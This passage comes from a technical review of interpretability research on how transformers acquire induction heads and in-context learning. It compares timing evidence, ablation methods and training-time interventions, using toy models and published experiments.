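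The same entry discusses a simpler source of spurious matches. If one region of a dartboard lies inside another, a dart that hits the inner region also hits the outer one, so the two events are correlated only because they overlap. Measures of circuits and capabilities can overlap too. A researcher who dates induction heads by how well they copy random tokens, and the capability by how well the model repeats random strings, is measuring nearly the same event twice. The token-loss difference on ordinary text is a better measure of the capability because the definition of an induction head does not imply that this difference will rise.

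### Why the parts of a circuit appear together

Ordinary learning can also produce joint onsets without any special event. Suppose a circuit needs three components, with strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, and is only as strong as their product. Let the loss be

*L* = ½(1 − *abc*)²

so that it reaches zero when the product is 1. Gradient descent with very small steps changes *a* at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = *bc*(1 − *abc*)

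and changes *b* and *c* by the matching formulas. The factor *bc* means that *a* gets almost no training signal while the other two components are weak.

If all three start at the same small value, they stay equal, and d*a*/d*t* ≈ *a*². The time needed to go from *a*₀ to *a*₁ is then 1/*a*₀ − 1/*a*₁. Going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 100 − 2 = 98 units of time, and going from 0.5 to 0.95 takes less than 2 more. (At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit is 100 steps.)

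| Time | Each component | Product *abc* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 | 0.500 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 95 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.492 |
| 98.1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.383 |
| 99.2 | 0.80 | 0.512 | 0.119 |
| 99.8 | 0.95 | 0.857 | 0.010 |

The loss stays within 2% of its starting value for 95 units and then drops almost to zero in the next five, as all three components rise sharply. None of them is more responsible than the others, since setting any one to zero would return the loss to 0.5, and their timing can't be used to rank them.

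Even when the components start at different values, their curves may not show which one most affected the timing of the drop. Suppose *a* starts at 0.3 and the other two at 0.01. The weaker components now reach 0.5 after about 12 units instead of 98, so the early strength of *a* makes the drop come much sooner. After 8 units, however, *a* has risen only from 0.30 to 0.32, while *b* and *c* have grown more than tenfold. A researcher looking for what changed just before the drop would probably pick *b* and *c*.

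The plateau also depends on how many components have to work together. With two, the growth rate is roughly *a* instead of *a*², and the climb from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 4 units. With one, the loss falls fastest at the start, so there is no plateau.

This is a stripped-down version of a model by Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022), in which the product of learned vectors has to match a target. Singh and colleagues extended it to three vectors, with the loss

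*L* = ½ Σ (*a*ᵢ\* *b*ⱼ\* *c*ₖ\* − *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ *c*ₖ)²

where the starred values are the targets and the sum runs over all combinations of entries. When all three vectors are zero, the gradient vanishes even though the loss is at neither a minimum nor a maximum. Such a place is called a saddle point, and training that starts near it gets away slowly.

Singh's group then held two of the vectors at their target values throughout training, and the remaining vector learned smoothly. When they instead tracked that vector at checkpoints of an ordinary run, they saw a jump both in its angle to the target and in the loss computed with the other two vectors replaced by their targets. So a component that learns smoothly by itself can look as if it forms abruptly, because its training signal depends on the other components. For this reason Singh and colleagues describe progress measures as correlational,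 even those that involve an ablation at every checkpoint. They later applied the same method of holding parts fixed to transformers.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) presents a related model that represents each skill as a separate function. New skills can also emerge suddenly in that model as training time, data or model size increases.

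These models leave out most of what happens in a language model, including its usual loss function and optimizer. Even in the simple setting, the plateau can shorten or disappear if the target is a sum of many products instead of one, because random starting values are then more likely to be partly right. Still, the models show that a joint onset needs no unusual explanation, since a circuit with several necessary parts would be expected to produce one.

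### Other circuits in the same window

For large models, the alternative that Olsson and colleagues took most seriously is that other circuits forming in the same window supply much of the gain. If so, removing induction heads during the window would undo only some of the improvement, and the improved tokens would fall into several groups, including some that copying cannot explain. Splitting the loss by token, as Kangaslahti and colleagues did, could reveal such groups even if they start improving too close together to date separately.

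The toy model gives a reason to expect this kind of clustering. Suppose a second circuit uses component *a* along with two components of its own, *d* and *e*, and serves a skill that matters a tenth as much to the loss:

*L* = ½(1 − *abc*)² + 0.1 × ½(1 − *ade*)²

Suppose again that every component starts at 0.01. If the rarer skill had to develop its own version of *a*, *d* and *e* would need about 980 units to reach 0.5. With a shared *a*, they need only about 135, because the common skill has already brought *a* close to 1. The delay between the two skills shrinks from nearly 900 units to under 40. In a transformer, *a* could be a previous-token head that several later heads use.

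In the model Singh's group trained, all eight second-layer heads came to behave at least somewhat like induction heads, and Head 3 was the earliest and strongest. They also trained versions in which only one second-layer head was active. Each head could learn the task alone, but the order changed. Head 1, the second to emerge in the full model, was the third slowest by itself. Singh and colleagues suggest that the presence of Head 3 may have made Head 1 develop sooner. If so, the order in which heads appear partly reflects their effects on each other, and a head's early onset in one model is a poor guide to how readily it forms on its own.

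### When the fall in loss helps to build the circuit

The influence could also run from the loss to the circuit. With the usual loss for language models, the training signal from a token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Tokens that the model already predicts well contribute little, so learning to predict some tokens changes which tokens dominate the signal.

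Suppose that a model gives the correct token a probability of *p* = 0.5 on 90 out of 100 tokens, which are easy, and *p* = 0.1 on the other 10, which require context. If each token's training signal is 1 − *p*, the context tokens supply 9 out of 54 units, or 17%. Once the model learns the easy tokens to *p* = 0.9, the context tokens supply 9 out of 18, or half. Their signal hasn't grown, but common optimizers such as Adam divide each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so the context tokens now cause larger changes in weights that both kinds of token affect. A fall in loss on easy tokens could therefore make induction heads form earlier.

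A circuit can also grow little because another mechanism has already reduced the error. In the toy model, the factor 1 − *abc* is the remaining error, and the circuit stops growing as this factor approaches zero. In an extreme case, the networks that Prieto and colleagues studied stalled once rounding had brought their training loss to zero.

If a fall in the loss causes the circuit to form, the loss should start falling before the circuit affects the model's output, and lowering the loss in some other way should change when the circuit forms. Closely spaced checkpoints can test the first prediction. Olsson and colleagues' ablations are evidence against it in small attention-only models, where in-context learning depended on induction heads from the start of the transition. An earlier fall in the loss on easy words could still have affected when the transition began.

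Influence can also run in both directions at once. A weak induction head slightly improves predictions on repeated text, which makes its partner heads more useful, and their growth then strengthens the training signal for the induction head. In a loop like this, there may be no useful answer to whether the circuit or the capability came first, no matter how often the researcher saves checkpoints. Holding one part of the loop fixed would at least show how much the rest depends on it.

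## Is ablation stronger evidence than timing?

Ablation is stronger evidence than timing for the mechanism claim because it directly tests whether a finished model depends on a component. It provides much less evidence about how the model acquired a capability, because the component is removed only after training. Ablation results can also be hard to interpret. Two studies of induction heads in large models reached nearly opposite conclusions, probably in large part because they removed different sets of heads.

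### Why an intervention can separate cases that correlation cannot

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories on which *C* causes *E* if changing *C* in the right way would change *E*. In one of its examples, falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so the needle and the storms are correlated. But moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

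It is hard to say what "the right way" means. Suppose the person checks the air pressure first and sets the needle to match. The needle will still predict storms, although it doesn't cause them. Or suppose a doctor gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because of the placebo effect. Giving them the drug caused the recovery, even though the drug itself had no effect.

James Woodward's interventionist account, published in 2003, avoids both problems by defining an intervention more strictly. Roughly, an intervention on *C* has to do three things:

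1. It sets *C* by itself, so that *C* no longer depends on its usual causes.
2. It is independent of anything else that causes *E*.
3. It affects *E* only through *C*, if it affects *E* at all.

Ablation comes close to meeting these conditions. The researcher runs a model twice on the same text and overwrites one head's output in the second run, so that output no longer depends on the earlier layers. Because the weights and the text are the same in both runs, any difference in the model's predictions must have come through that head's output.

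Ablation distinguishes a head that produces a capability from one that contributes nothing to it and forms at the same time only because both have a common cause. The two cases look identical in a training curve, but removing the head should damage the capability only in the first.

Ablating a head by overwriting its output removes the information the head carried, but it may also give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Some of the drop in performance could come from these unfamiliar inputs rather than the missing information.

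### What the finished model cannot reveal

The formation and prerequisite claims are about what happened during training, so ablating a finished model can miss a role that a component once had. Singh and colleagues found a small example in their two-layer image-labelling network. Its first-layer heads can affect the answer by feeding the second-layer heads or by contributing to the output directly. When the researchers cut only the direct route in the finished network, accuracy fell by just 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. When they repeated the test at earlier checkpoints, they found that the direct route had once helped to lower the loss.

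### Which heads do few-shot tasks depend on?

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models. Seven came from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four were versions of GPT-2, and the last was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they used a test that other researchers had developed:

1. Average a head's output over ordinary prompts for one task, such as naming capitals.
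2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts' examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace this head's output with the average from the first step.

The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer. If that probability rises from 0.05 to 0.12, the score is 0.07. A high score means the head's output carries information about which task to do, even when the prompt doesn't.

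Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing many induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that carry task information.

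Yin and Steinhardt's first ablations did not account for this problem. They removed between 1% and 20% of heads by replacing each head's output with its average. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function-vector heads reduced it even more, especially in larger models. The difference between induction and function-vector heads shrank as they removed more heads, possibly because the two sets then had more heads in common.

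They then repeated the experiment "with exclusion". When removing induction heads, they spared any that also ranked in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads now did about as little damage to few-shot accuracy as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still did substantial damage. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had similar effects.

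In most models above about 345 million parameters, the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed with size. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect on this metric than removing random heads. Few-shot accuracy, however, depended most on function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt considered this difference between metrics the main reason their conclusion differed from that of Olsson and colleagues.

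However, exclusion leaves intact the heads that score highly on both measures. Such a head might use induction-like attention to find the relevant examples and then pass on information about the task, but its whole contribution would be attributed to function vectors. The result therefore shows that large models can do few-shot tasks without the heads that are *only* induction heads, but not that induction is unimportant.

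At early checkpoints of the Pythia models, many heads that later became strong function-vector heads had induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then declined as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

They suggested two explanations. Induction may help a model learn a better mechanism that then replaces it, although this doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, these heads may do other things as well as induction, so that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. That is hard to reconcile with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads with low induction scores.

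If the stepping-stone account is right, ablating the finished model is a poor way to learn how its heads developed. By the end of training, ablating the pure induction heads barely affects few-shot performance, yet many of the heads that do matter for it began as induction heads. Removing induction heads during training would test whether function-vector heads still develop without them, but Yin and Steinhardt left that experiment to future work.

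### Why another study found induction heads essential

Crosbie and Shutova ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score, then removed the top 1% or 3%, which in Llama is about 10 or 31 of 1,024 heads. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, so a difference between layers could not explain the result.

Some of their tasks used made-up labels. In one, the model had to label a string of letters "Foo" if it repeated two letters in turn, as in X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. In another, it had to tell pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) from pairs such as "couch soldier" (furniture and a profession). With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy was as follows, where guessing gives about 50%:

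| Task and model | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Letters, InternLM2 | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Word pairs, Llama | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, InternLM2 | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

On ordinary language tasks, they measured how much the model gained from ten examples compared with none. Removing the top 1% of induction heads from Llama cut this gain by 63.8% on a test of whether sentences were subjective, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a sentiment test the cut was 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. Hate-speech detection was an exception, because removing induction heads from Llama did not clearly do more harm than removing random ones.

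Crosbie and Shutova also tried to show that the heads matter because of what they attend to. They kept the heads but blocked each token from attending to whatever had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. Doing this to the top 1% of heads in Llama reduced accuracy on the letter task to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% after removing them. In InternLM2, accuracy was lower after blocking the pattern in the top 3% of heads (61.2%) than after removing them (72.5%).

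They took this as evidence that the heads depend on the induction pattern. But blocking may have done more harm for another reason. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head that cannot attend to its usual target attends more to other tokens. It may then pass on the wrong information, which could be worse than passing on an average.

The overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads is a better explanation than the choice of metric for why Crosbie and Shutova disagree with Yin and Steinhardt, since both studies measured few-shot accuracy. Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads without sparing those with high function-vector scores. When Yin and Steinhardt did the same, they also found that removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. The raw results are therefore fairly consistent, and the dispute is about which property of the removed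 heads accounts for the drop.

Blocking the attention pattern provides some evidence for induction, but the evidence is inconclusive because a function-vector head that gets its information through induction-like attention would lose that information too. The obvious next test is ablation with exclusion on Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B, which neither study included.

Crosbie and Shutova's classification tasks may also have contributed, because they had only two or four labels, which makes copying an answer from the examples especially useful.

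Crosbie and Shutova call induction heads "essential" in their title, but they acknowledge that their experiments cannot show whether other mechanisms also contribute. Disabling one part of a model can show that the part matters, but not that it is the only part that does.

How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how researchers built it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) compares three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One was an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters. Another started shallow and grew to the same depth by duplicating layers during training, and the third passed its input through the same block of layers twice. Removing induction heads harmed few-shot performance and the prediction of later tokens more in the grown and looped models than in the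 ordinary one, although function-vector heads remained important. Most of the grown model's strong induction heads descended from ones that had formed while it was still shallow. An ablation result for one model may therefore not hold for another, even if both learned from the same text.

### How redundancy hides a component's importance

Removing heads one at a time can be misleading when several do the same job. In Singh and colleagues' trained network, removing Head 3, the strongest of eight induction-like heads, lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any of the others had almost no visible effect. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the network hardly used induction heads.

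The researchers then switched off every head in the second layer except one. With only Head 3 active, the network still answered about 98% of prompts correctly, roughly as well as when only Head 3 was removed. Several other heads also did well alone, and those with stronger induction patterns generally did better. The earlier half of the circuit was redundant too. The network had three previous-token heads, and any one of them was enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads to perform above chance. Singh and colleagues therefore warned against relying only on removing heads.

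Keeping one head alone has the opposite weakness, because it shows what the head can do rather than what it normally contributes. An invented example makes the difference clear. Suppose a task has two possible answers, so that a model without either of two heads gets 50% right by guessing:

| | Heads that can replace each other | Heads that need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with both | 100% | 100% |
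| Accuracy with only one | 98% | 50% |
| Loss from removing one head | 2 points | 50 points |
| Gain from keeping one head alone | 48 points | 0 points |

Together, the two heads contribute 50 points in both cases. If they can replace each other, the effects of removing each one alone add up to only 4 points. If they depend on each other, as a previous-token head and an induction head do, the effects add up to 100 points, twice the true total. Researchers can't add up the shares they get from either kind of test.

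Redundancy may also explain the mixed ablation results in *Reading Without a Reader*. All eight of the small models it tested had a head with an induction score of at least 0.869, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Removing the top head clearly reduced copying in OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, but the effect was weak or not statistically significant in the GPT-2 models. Other heads might have taken over in those models, or the models might have relied on a different mechanism. Removing one head cannot distinguish these possibilities.

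One remedy is to remove all the induction heads together, as *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) did. On artificial token sequences, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Removing all the induction heads solves the problem of redundancy among them, but it also makes it more likely that some of the removed heads do something else as well.

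### What to put in a head's place

To remove a head, a researcher has to replace the output it passes to later layers. Zero ablation replaces that output with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over a set of texts, and resampling with the head's output on a different text chosen at random.

Suppose a head outputs 11 when the correct answer is "yes" and 9 when it is "no", and both answers are equally common. A later layer subtracts 10 and doubles the result, which gives the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". With the head intact, this difference is 2 in favour of the correct answer, and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻²), or 0.13 nats.

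| Replacement | What the later layer receives | Accuracy | Average loss | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Always 10 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Resampled | 9 or 11 at random | 50% | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Zero | Always 0 | 50% | 10.00 | 9.87 |

All three methods remove the same information and give the same accuracy, but the rise in loss differs by a factor of 17. Mean ablation leaves the two answers tied, so the model's choice is a guess. Resampling gives the later layer the wrong information half the time. Zero ablation gives it a value far outside the usual range, which makes it assign "no" a probability near 1. Real networks rescale inputs between layers, which would probably reduce these differences.

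Even "mean ablation" can refer to different experiments. Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts for their few-shot tasks, so the replacement may keep whatever those prompts have in common, such as their format as lists of solved examples. Crosbie and Shutova averaged over sentences from a general collection of written and spoken English, which would not preserve that information. Losing it could have made their ablations more damaging, although their random-head controls used the same kind of replacement and did much less harm.

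Repeating an ablation with several replacements makes it less likely that the result comes from one unusual replacement, but it doesn't address redundancy or overlap. Yin and Steinhardt repeated their few-shot ablations with zeros and with the output of a different head chosen at random, and reached the same conclusions.

### Ablation at every checkpoint

Researchers can combine the two kinds of evidence by repeating an ablation throughout training. Let *S*(*t*) be the model's score on a capability at step *t*, and *R*(*t*) its score at the same checkpoint with the circuit removed. The circuit's contribution at that step is *D*(*t*) = *S*(*t*) − *R*(*t*). For a rise in the score between steps *t*₁ and *t*₂, the share that comes through the circuit is then

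[*D*(*t*₂) − *D*(*t*₁)] / [*S*(*t*₂) − *S*(*t*₁)]

Suppose the token-loss difference rises from 0.10 to 0.40 nats while induction heads form. If the difference rises only from 0.09 to 0.15 with those heads ablated, their contribution has grown from 0.01 to 0.25, and that increase is 80% of the total gain. If it rises from 0.09 to 0.38 with them ablated, they account for about 3% of the gain. The training curves and the onsets would be the same in both cases.

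Ablating the new circuit during the loss change tests the formation claim much more directly than matching onsets does, because it measures whether the circuit's own output improved the score at that time. Olsson and colleagues did this for small models, and the restricted and excluded losses apply the same idea to grokking. The share of the improvement attributed to the circuit is only an estimate, since redundancy can make it too low and dependence between components can make it too high. Ablation also does not settle the prerequisite claim.

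Repeated ablation can also reveal that a component's role has changed. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied how Pythia models learn to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Early in training, the models prefer the repeated name for a time. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time. Its average loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout this period, so that loss did not show that the model had become worse at this task.

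Dahiya and Blondin disrupted the model's internal representation at the second mention of the repeated name, over a few middle layers. They used either the representation from a matching sentence with a different name there, or random values of the same overall size. They then measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name, so a positive number means that the model prefers the right answer:

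| | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | −0.753 | +3.790 |
| Representation from a matching sentence | +0.200 | −0.333 |
| Random values | +0.167 | −0.336 |

The same disruption helped the model at step 2,000 and harmed it at the end of training. An ablation of the finished model would have shown only that the representation was useful. The two replacements gave very similar results, which suggests that the effect came from losing the original information, not from inserting a particular new name.

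To find out which heads caused the early mistake, Dahiya and Blondin selected a set of heads on one group of prompts and tested them on another. They replaced each selected head's output with its average over many prompts without a repeated name, because an output from a single other prompt might carry a competing name. This increased the preference for the correct name in all four models they tested. When they changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads' effect followed the new name, which is good evidence that the heads were copying it.

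The finished models also have heads that lower the logit of the repeated name. In the 160-million-parameter model, the strongest of these gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention at step 2,000, but 85% at step 3,000, as the model began to recover. Replacing this head's output at the end of training lowered the logit difference by 2.66, although the model still chose correctly 78% of the time. Dahiya and Blondin concluded that the early dip occurred because copying was already active while suppression was still weak.

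They then put the suppressing head's final weights into the model from step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, about 35% of the improvement the model made by the end of training. In the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the same kind of transplant produced 68% and 41% of the improvement. The head's final weights were therefore enough to reverse the early preference on many prompts. But those weights came from long after the recovery, so the experiment doesn't show how much the head contributed at the time. Dahiya and Blondin also could not say why copying develops first, and thought that finding out would require changing the data or intervening during training.

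Barez and colleagues view timing more favourably, writing that the timing of a circuit's formation "helps provide causal evidence" that a single checkpoint cannot. They also caution that a sharp change in a coarse measure doesn't identify the components responsible, because many heads that each develop gradually can together produce an abrupt change. As causal support for induction heads, they cite Olsson and colleagues' smeared-key experiment, which changed the architecture before training began. Part of the result was about timing, since the transition came earlier in the two-layer model, but the causal evidence came from the change to the architecture.

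## What happens when training itself is altered?

Claiming that a circuit is a prerequisite for learning something means claiming that a model couldn't learn it if the circuit never formed. Repeated ablation can track what the circuit contributes during an ordinary training run, but the circuit still forms in that run. To find out what a model learns without the circuit, researchers have to train another model in which it doesn't form.

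Ablation can also make a useless structure look essential. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* warns that a network may fail to recover from losing a structure it does not truly rely on. Suppose that early in training a head adds 5 to some value, and that a later head learns to subtract 5 once the first head's output is no longer useful. The two cancel out, so removing the first head from the finished network leaves the value 5 too low. Accuracy may then fall, although the network would have done just as well if neither head had formed.

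A training-time intervention changes the architecture, data, loss or activations during training to promote or block a circuit. If blocking the circuit stops the capability from appearing, the result supports the claim that the circuit is a prerequisite, and if the capability appears anyway, the result is evidence against that claim. These experiments are harder to interpret than ablations because an ablation does not change the weights, while a change at step 1 affects every later update. By step 100,000, the altered network may differ from the ordinary one in many ways besides the missing circuit.

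### Supplying parts of a circuit

Singh and colleagues supplied parts of a circuit instead of blocking them. In their method, called clamping, they overwrote chosen activations throughout training with the values that a perfect circuit would produce, and the rest of the network learned around them. They used their two-layer image-labelling transformer with a single active head in the second layer, and divided the induction circuit's work into five steps:

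1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. That head copies the previous token's content to the current position.
3. The second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the running total.
4. The second-layer head matches its query to the right key.
5. The second-layer head copies the value it finds to the output.

In the prompt "A 0 B 1 A", the letters stand for images and the numbers for labels, so the right answer is 0. To supply steps 1 and 2, the researchers ran the second layer twice. The first run used the input "A A 0 B A", in which the second, third and fourth positions each hold the content of the token before them in the original prompt. The head can then find the A stored at the second position. The second run reused the resulting attention pattern on the original prompt, where the second position holds the label 0.

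The loss curve changed as they supplied more of the steps:

| Steps supplied | Loss curve |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| 1 | Similar plateau and drop |
| 1 and 2 | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| 5, and the values in 3 | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| 1, 2 and 4, and the queries and keys in 3 | Smooth decline |
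| 1, 2 and 5, and the values in 3 | Nearly smooth decline |

In the toy model that motivated this experiment, the plateau disappeared only when a single part was left to learn. By the same reasoning, Singh and colleagues inferred that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden drop in loss. One carries out steps 1 and 2 in the first layer, another matches queries to keys, and the third copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers had focused on matching and often assumed that copying was easy. None of the clamps left the first-layer subcircuit as the only part to learn, so the evidence that it forms a single smooth part is less direct than for the other two.

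The division also helped explain why harder data delays induction heads. When the researchers added more image classes, the network took longer to learn matching but not copying. Adding more labels made copying much slower to learn but did not slow matching.

As in the toy model, testing saved checkpoints gave a different result from altering training. The network learned copying smoothly when Singh and colleagues supplied a perfect induction pattern throughout training, but copying still seemed to appear in a jump when they put the pattern into each checkpoint of an ordinary run.

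Clamping can have side effects. The researchers first tried inserting trained weights into the first layer, but the network learned much faster with weights from a run that shared its random seed than with weights from other seeds. Different runs store the same information in different directions, and a second layer that starts from one seed apparently works better with that seed's first layer. The researchers therefore switched to overwriting activations. Even then, forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying.

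Clamping gives good evidence about why the drop in this network is sudden. But the labels are random in every prompt, so matching and copying make up almost the entire task. The experiment therefore cannot show whether induction heads lead to other kinds of in-context learning.

### Training with three adjustable numbers

Muşat and colleagues asked whether an induction head depends on any other part of the network while it forms. They built a simplified transformer with two single-head attention layers and a linear output layer. Each prompt listed *N* items with their labels and then repeated one item, whose label the model had to produce. Each item and label was a list of *D* random numbers.

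The model has 28*D*² weights, or 114,688 if *D* is 64. But Muşat and colleagues proved that training can move them in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. Each way corresponds to a number they call a pseudo-parameter, which multiplies a fixed pattern of weights, so a whole block of a weight matrix grows or shrinks together. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every update averages over all possible data, and that rotating the items, labels or position markers leaves the data distribution unchanged. Such a rotation must then leave the average gradient unchanged too, which is possible only for a few simple patterns of weights.

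Only three of the 19 became large in ordinary training, and together they form an induction head. The first (α) makes each label attend to the item before it, the second (β) makes the final item attend to the label that has stored a matching item, and the third (γ) sends that label to the output.

The researchers then trained the model with only these three pseudo-parameters free to change. The loss fell in much the same way as before, but slightly sooner. The induction head in this model therefore did not require any of the other 16.

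They also proved that, with only these three free and some further assumptions about the data, the parts always form in reverse order. At the start, both attention layers average over the context. The average includes the right label, so the output (γ) can begin to learn from it, although the signal is only about 1/*N* as strong as with perfect attention. The second layer (β) forms next, from a signal proportional to 1/*N*², because it also depends on what the untrained first layer happens to retrieve. The first layer (α) starts last and then forms quickly. For long lists, doubling the number of pairs makes the output take about twice as long to form and the complete head about four times as long.

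Previous-token attention was the last part of this circuit to appear, although it is the first step in the finished computation. The order in which parts appear is therefore a poor guide to the order in which a circuit uses them.

This experiment shows that the three parts are sufficient, but it does not test what happens to in-context learning when an induction head cannot form. The model is also far simpler than a language model, which has MLP blocks and many other ways to reduce its loss.

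### Suppressing grammatical attention

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* tried to block the attention heads in BERT that point from a word to others connected to it grammatically. To fill in the word "nests", for example, BERT can use the verb "builds" and the adjective "ugly". The paper measured how often the best head for each kind of grammatical relation pointed to the right word. It tested grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. The model is correct when it gives the acceptable sentence a higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

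In three ordinary runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Grammatical attention rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply somewhat later.

To test whether the attention was responsible, the experimenters added a term to the loss:

*L* = *L*₀ + λ Σ γ(*i*, *j*)

Here *L*₀ is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over pairs of grammatically connected words, and γ(*i*, *j*) is the highest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalizes this attention, and a negative λ rewards it. If λ is 0.001 and a passage has 400 such pairs, each with a weight of 0.8, the penalty is 0.001 × 400 × 0.8 = 0.32.

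The results below are averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the experimenters trained each model further on these tasks before testing it.

| Grammatical attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalized for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

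Penalizing the attention structure throughout training removed the sharp rise in BLiMP accuracy and lowered the final score. The experimenters concluded that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, but that claim is too strong for the final scores. The suppressed model still scored 17 points above chance, compared with 24 for the ordinary model. They acknowledge in their discussion that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. The structure seems necessary for the sudden improvement, but not for most of the grammatical ability that BLiMP measures.

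The penalty may also have changed more than its target. It discourages attention to the words that are often most useful for filling a gap, whether or not any head specializes in grammar. The ordinary loss and the GLUE score worsened too, so the BLiMP score could be lower partly because the model is worse overall. Training a model with an equal penalty on attention to other useful words would help separate these explanations.

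Rewarding the attention did not improve the grammar score either, and it made the other two scores much worse. This may be because the model was rewarded for attending to grammatical neighbours even when other words would be more helpful.

The timing of the penalty also mattered. Under suppression, the loss had a separate early drop at around step 6,000, which the experimenters attributed to a competing strategy. Stopping the penalty before this drop allowed grammatical attention to form later, sometimes more strongly than usual. When the penalty stopped after the drop, grammatical attention did not rise sharply, and stopping it during the drop produced the worst models. Suppressing grammatical attention for 3,000 steps gave a small benefit, but this was no longer significant after longer training.

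Researchers can also use the training data to promote a circuit. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, began a model's training with 1.2 billion tokens chosen to help an induction-like circuit form, without changing the training data as a whole. The model matched the ordinary model's final validation score after 82 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and it stayed ahead for the rest of training. In a smaller model, the order of the same examples also affected the results, except with web text. These results suggest that forming the circuit early is useful, but the chosen examples could also have taught the model other things.

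### Why blocking induction heads is difficult

To find out whether few-shot learning could develop without induction heads, Şahin and colleagues first tried to block the heads directly. They penalized the induction attention pattern on strings of random tokens, but the model learned to avoid the pattern only on those strings and kept using it on ordinary text. They then applied the penalty to ordinary training text. This lowered the prefix-matching scores, but the model could still copy because its heads had learned to read the same information from the position next to the usual one.

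Resetting the heads also failed to prevent induction heads from forming. Each time a head's prefix-matching score passed 0.3, the researchers replaced its weights with random ones. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced three times as many induction heads as ordinary training. When they also reset the optimizer's record of past gradients for those heads, training stalled and every head's prefix-matching score rose.

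These failures are a reason for caution about the grammar experiment, because a model under a penalty on attention might get grammatical information indirectly, in a way the measurements miss. They also led Şahin and colleagues to leave the heads intact and remove the training incentive to learn copying.

### Removing the reward for copying

Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves the text unchanged but omits the token at position *j* from the loss if the pair (*x*ⱼ₋₁, *x*ⱼ) has already appeared in the same context. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the remaining tokens.

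In "the red fox ran and the red fox slept", the second "red" and the second "fox" do not count, because "the red" and "red fox" appeared earlier. The second "the" and "slept" still count, because "and the" and "fox slept" are new.

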